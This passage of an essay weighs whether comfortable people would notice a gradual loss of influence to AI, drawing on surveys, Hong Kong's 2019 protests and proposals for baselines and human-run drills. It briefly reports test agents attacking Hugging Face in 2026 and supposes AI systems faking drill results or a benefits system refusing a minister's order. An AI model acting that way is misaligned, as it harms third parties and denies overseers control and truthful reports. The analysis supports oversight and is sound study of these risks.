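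International figures don't go back as far. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) covers 33 member countries. On average, 68 per cent of people in these countries believe that voting influences what the government does, but only 31 per cent believe that people like them have a say. The gap makes sense, since a voter can believe that elections matter and still feel that nobody consults her between them.

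Having a say also seems to matter to people apart from money. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 69 per cent of those who felt they had a say trusted their national government, compared with 22 per cent of those who didn't. That 47-point gap is much larger than the 18-point gap between people with and without financial worries. This gives some support to the hope that comfortable people will object to losing their voice. But the causation could run the other way, because people who trust a government for other reasons may feel that it listens to them. Among supporters of a governing party, 38 per cent felt they had a say, compared with 25 per cent of other people, although supporters' votes count for no more than anyone else's.

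The results have hardly changed. In the 19 countries with comparable data, 31 per cent of people felt they had a say in 2021 and 2023, and 32 per cent did in 2025. During this period, ChatGPT was released and AI spread rapidly through offices and government departments. Perhaps people lost no influence in those years, or perhaps the question can't detect such a loss. The share also has little room to fall, since more than two thirds of people already don't feel they have a say.

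Trust in government has a similar problem. In June 2023, Pew Research Center found that 16 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, among the lowest results in nearly seventy years. A 2026 poll that used a different question put trust at 27 per cent, according to Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. If people have distrusted their government for decades, they can learn little about AI from another year of distrust.

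Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In the OECD countries, more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure safeguards such as human oversight. So people already worry about control, even though they haven't suffered from lacking it. But wanting more control over a chatbot or a job application is a narrower concern than wanting more say over how an economy develops.

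Self-reports also depend on what people expect. The OECD says its survey is valuable because it captures how people interpret government action compared with their expectations. If people gradually stop expecting to have a say, they may report being satisfied with less influence. A survey in 2050 could then produce the same 31 per cent as today's, even if respondents had much less influence than their parents did.

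### Comparing with the neighbours

People can compare how they and their neighbours are faring without statistics or a questionnaire. Davidson relies on such comparisons when he expects people to copy neighbours who flourish and not those whom AI harms. A co-author of the Kulveit paper replied that even the world's richest man can be full of ideas that are bad for him. Davidson answered that those ideas had generally reduced the man's power and influence, and that an idea that kept him on his phone constantly would not spread for long.

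There is disagreement over whether success is a good sign of a healthy culture. For people who lose influence in comfort, it may be misleading. Suppose one country lets its AI systems act without restriction, and its families' incomes grow by 6 per cent a year. Its neighbour keeps people in charge of important decisions, and incomes there grow by 3 per cent. After twenty years, families in the first country earn 3.2 times what they did at the start, and families in the second 1.8 times. Visitors to the first country would notice the better hospitals and bigger houses but not that its citizens could no longer change how the country was run, so many would go home wanting to copy it.

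In Christiano's story, the states that slow down fall behind, so they would also look like a warning against slowing down. Comparing living standards would then encourage the loss of influence that defenders of the detection objection hope the comparison would reveal.

If everyone declines together, people may have nobody to compare themselves with. A teenager can see that he spends too much time with an AI companion if his friends spend less, but six hours a day looks normal if they all do the same. Isolated communities might provide a contrast, as the Amish do for people who wonder how much technology they need. But most Americans who admire the Amish don't join them, and the Amish seem poorer by most Americans' standards.

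People can also compare the present with the past. Someone who remembers a council that overruled its planners will notice when it stops doing so, but her grandchildren will know about the change only from what she tells them.

### From comparison to anger

Noticing a disadvantage doesn't reliably make people act. *Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 210 studies, with about 186,000 respondents, of people's judgment that they or their group are worse off than some standard, and their anger or resentment about it. Researchers have used relative deprivation to predict protest, crime, prejudice and ill health, often with weak and inconsistent results. The links were stronger when studies measured the sense of injustice as well as the comparison, and when the deprivation and the outcome were at the same level, such as a group's disadvantage and that group's protests.

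This partly supports premise 3. Relative deprivation doesn't require material hardship, and a well-paid engineer can resent a system that ignores her. But she has to see her position as unjust and as shared by her group. Gradual disempowerment might give her little reason to see it either way, as long as she is getting richer and no official has broken a promise to her. The meta-analysis also covers many kinds of deprivation and outcome, so it doesn't show how strongly people would react to a loss of control that left their incomes intact.

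### Hong Kong in 2019

Hong Kong offers more direct evidence that prosperous people will fight for control. Its output per person in 2019 was nearly 49,000 US dollars, higher than Britain's. That spring, the government proposed a law that would have let it send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Organisers said that nearly two million people, more than one in four residents, marched against the bill on 16 June. The police put the crowd at 338,000 at its peak, which is still about one in 22 residents.

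Not all the marchers were comfortable. Hong Kong has severe inequality and some of the least affordable housing in the world, and cramped flats may have added to the anger. But the protesters' main demands were about the bill, the police and the right to elect their leaders, not rents. The protests are strong evidence against the view that people won't mobilise until they are hungry.

But they had advantages that people in a whimper story might lack. They remembered having more freedom, could compare their courts and newspapers with those across the border, and knew who wanted the bill. The threat was also partly personal, since a bookseller or an activist could imagine standing trial on the mainland.

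They also had a specific event to respond to. Hong Kong's people had been losing political influence before 2019, as courts disqualified elected legislators and the government banned a pro-independence party. But the annual democracy march in July 2018 drew only about 50,000 people, even by the organisers' count. Eleven months later, the extradition bill brought out far larger crowds. People's attachment to their freedoms can't have grown that much in so short a time. After a series of separate losses, the bill gave them a single decision they could try to stop.

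They succeeded in the short run. The government suspended the bill in June and later withdrew it, and pro-democracy candidates won a huge majority in that November's district elections. But in June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and in 2021 it cut the directly elected share of the legislature from half to less than a quarter. People in Hong Kong noticed and acted, but the point of no return may already have passed, so the case supports premise 3 and counts against premise 4.

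### Loud crises and quiet losses

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises will also draw attention away from the slow erosion of human influence. In this account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic short-term problems seem more urgent than slow ones. Governments then devote their money and their best analysts to emergencies. After enough emergencies, nobody is left who could forecast a slow problem, let alone correct it, and officials increasingly rely on AI systems because human deliberation seems to take too many resources.

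Suppose a ministry has ten analysts who study how much the government depends on AI. It moves five of them to deal with a cyberattack and three more to deal with a banking panic. Their work had no deadline, so no minister asks for them back. Nobody decides to end the research, but two years later the ministry doesn't know whether its staff could still run the benefits system by hand.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to a level from which it cannot recover within 15 to 20 years if governments do nothing, and within 25 to 35 years if they adopt standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real governments, so they can't be used to predict dates. The mechanism is plausible, but Hong Kong shows that a crisis can also draw attention to a slow loss. Whether it does depends on whether the crisis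 is about the loss. A flood would take the analysts away from their work, but if an automated benefits system refused a minister's order, people would listen to them.

### The alarm of 2026

A case closer to the subject came in 2026, when many people who were in no material distress became alarmed about AI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. A similarly titled employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was part of the same alarm. Employees of the leading AI companies are among the best paid in the world, so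 material hardship can't explain their concern.

Sudden incidents explain much of the response, particularly OpenAI's pauses, but not all of it. Amodei also wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry", which is a trend rather than an incident. That same month, in a post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is the kind of indicator Kulveit and colleagues wanted, but it has the weakness described above, since Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

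The alarm is good evidence that comfortable people can recognise a danger from AI and demand action, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a loss of influence that left them comfortable. When an AI system breaks into a company, there is a victim, a date and a log of what the system did. Outside evaluators might stop that system but pass a planning system that gives a town excellent advice for twenty years. Even if the town could no longer do without the planning system, there would be no victim, date or log to point to.

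In Part II of his post, Christiano also suggested that people may not respond to systemic risk without a clear warning shot, and may never get a medium-sized one if they are good at stopping small failures early. An AI company that fixes every embarrassing fault within a day makes its systems safer in the short run, but it also removes faults that might have led people to ask how much they depend on those systems.

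### Baselines, independent tests and something to rally around

To notice a loss of influence without hardship, people need to know how much influence they had before. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many systems have no external reference point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, objects that their argument nevertheless assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to correct mistakes, and that their conclusions need re-examining if this is wrong. Governments could at least record a baseline now. They could count, for example, how often ministers reject official advice and how often a court or parliament makes them change course. If rejections fell from one in five to one in a thousand, the advice might have improved or ministers might have stopped judging it, but the record would give people a reason to find out which.

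People also need a check that doesn't depend on the systems being checked. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which includes keeping the necessary expertise. The most convincing way to do this is to try. A city could run its buses with human drivers for one day a year, as schools hold fire drills. AI systems might still interfere with the drill or its results, but faking a bus that arrives with a driver in it would be much harder than faking a report that enough drivers are available.

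A drill could also provide the event that makes people notice. Hong Kong's residents had to wait for their government to propose a bill, and the alarm of 2026 came only after agents attacked a company. If half the buses don't run during a city's annual drill, thousands of passengers will learn that the city no longer has enough drivers, while everyone is still well fed and there may still be time to train more. But someone has to insist on holding the drill in years when it seems like a needless disruption to a working bus service.
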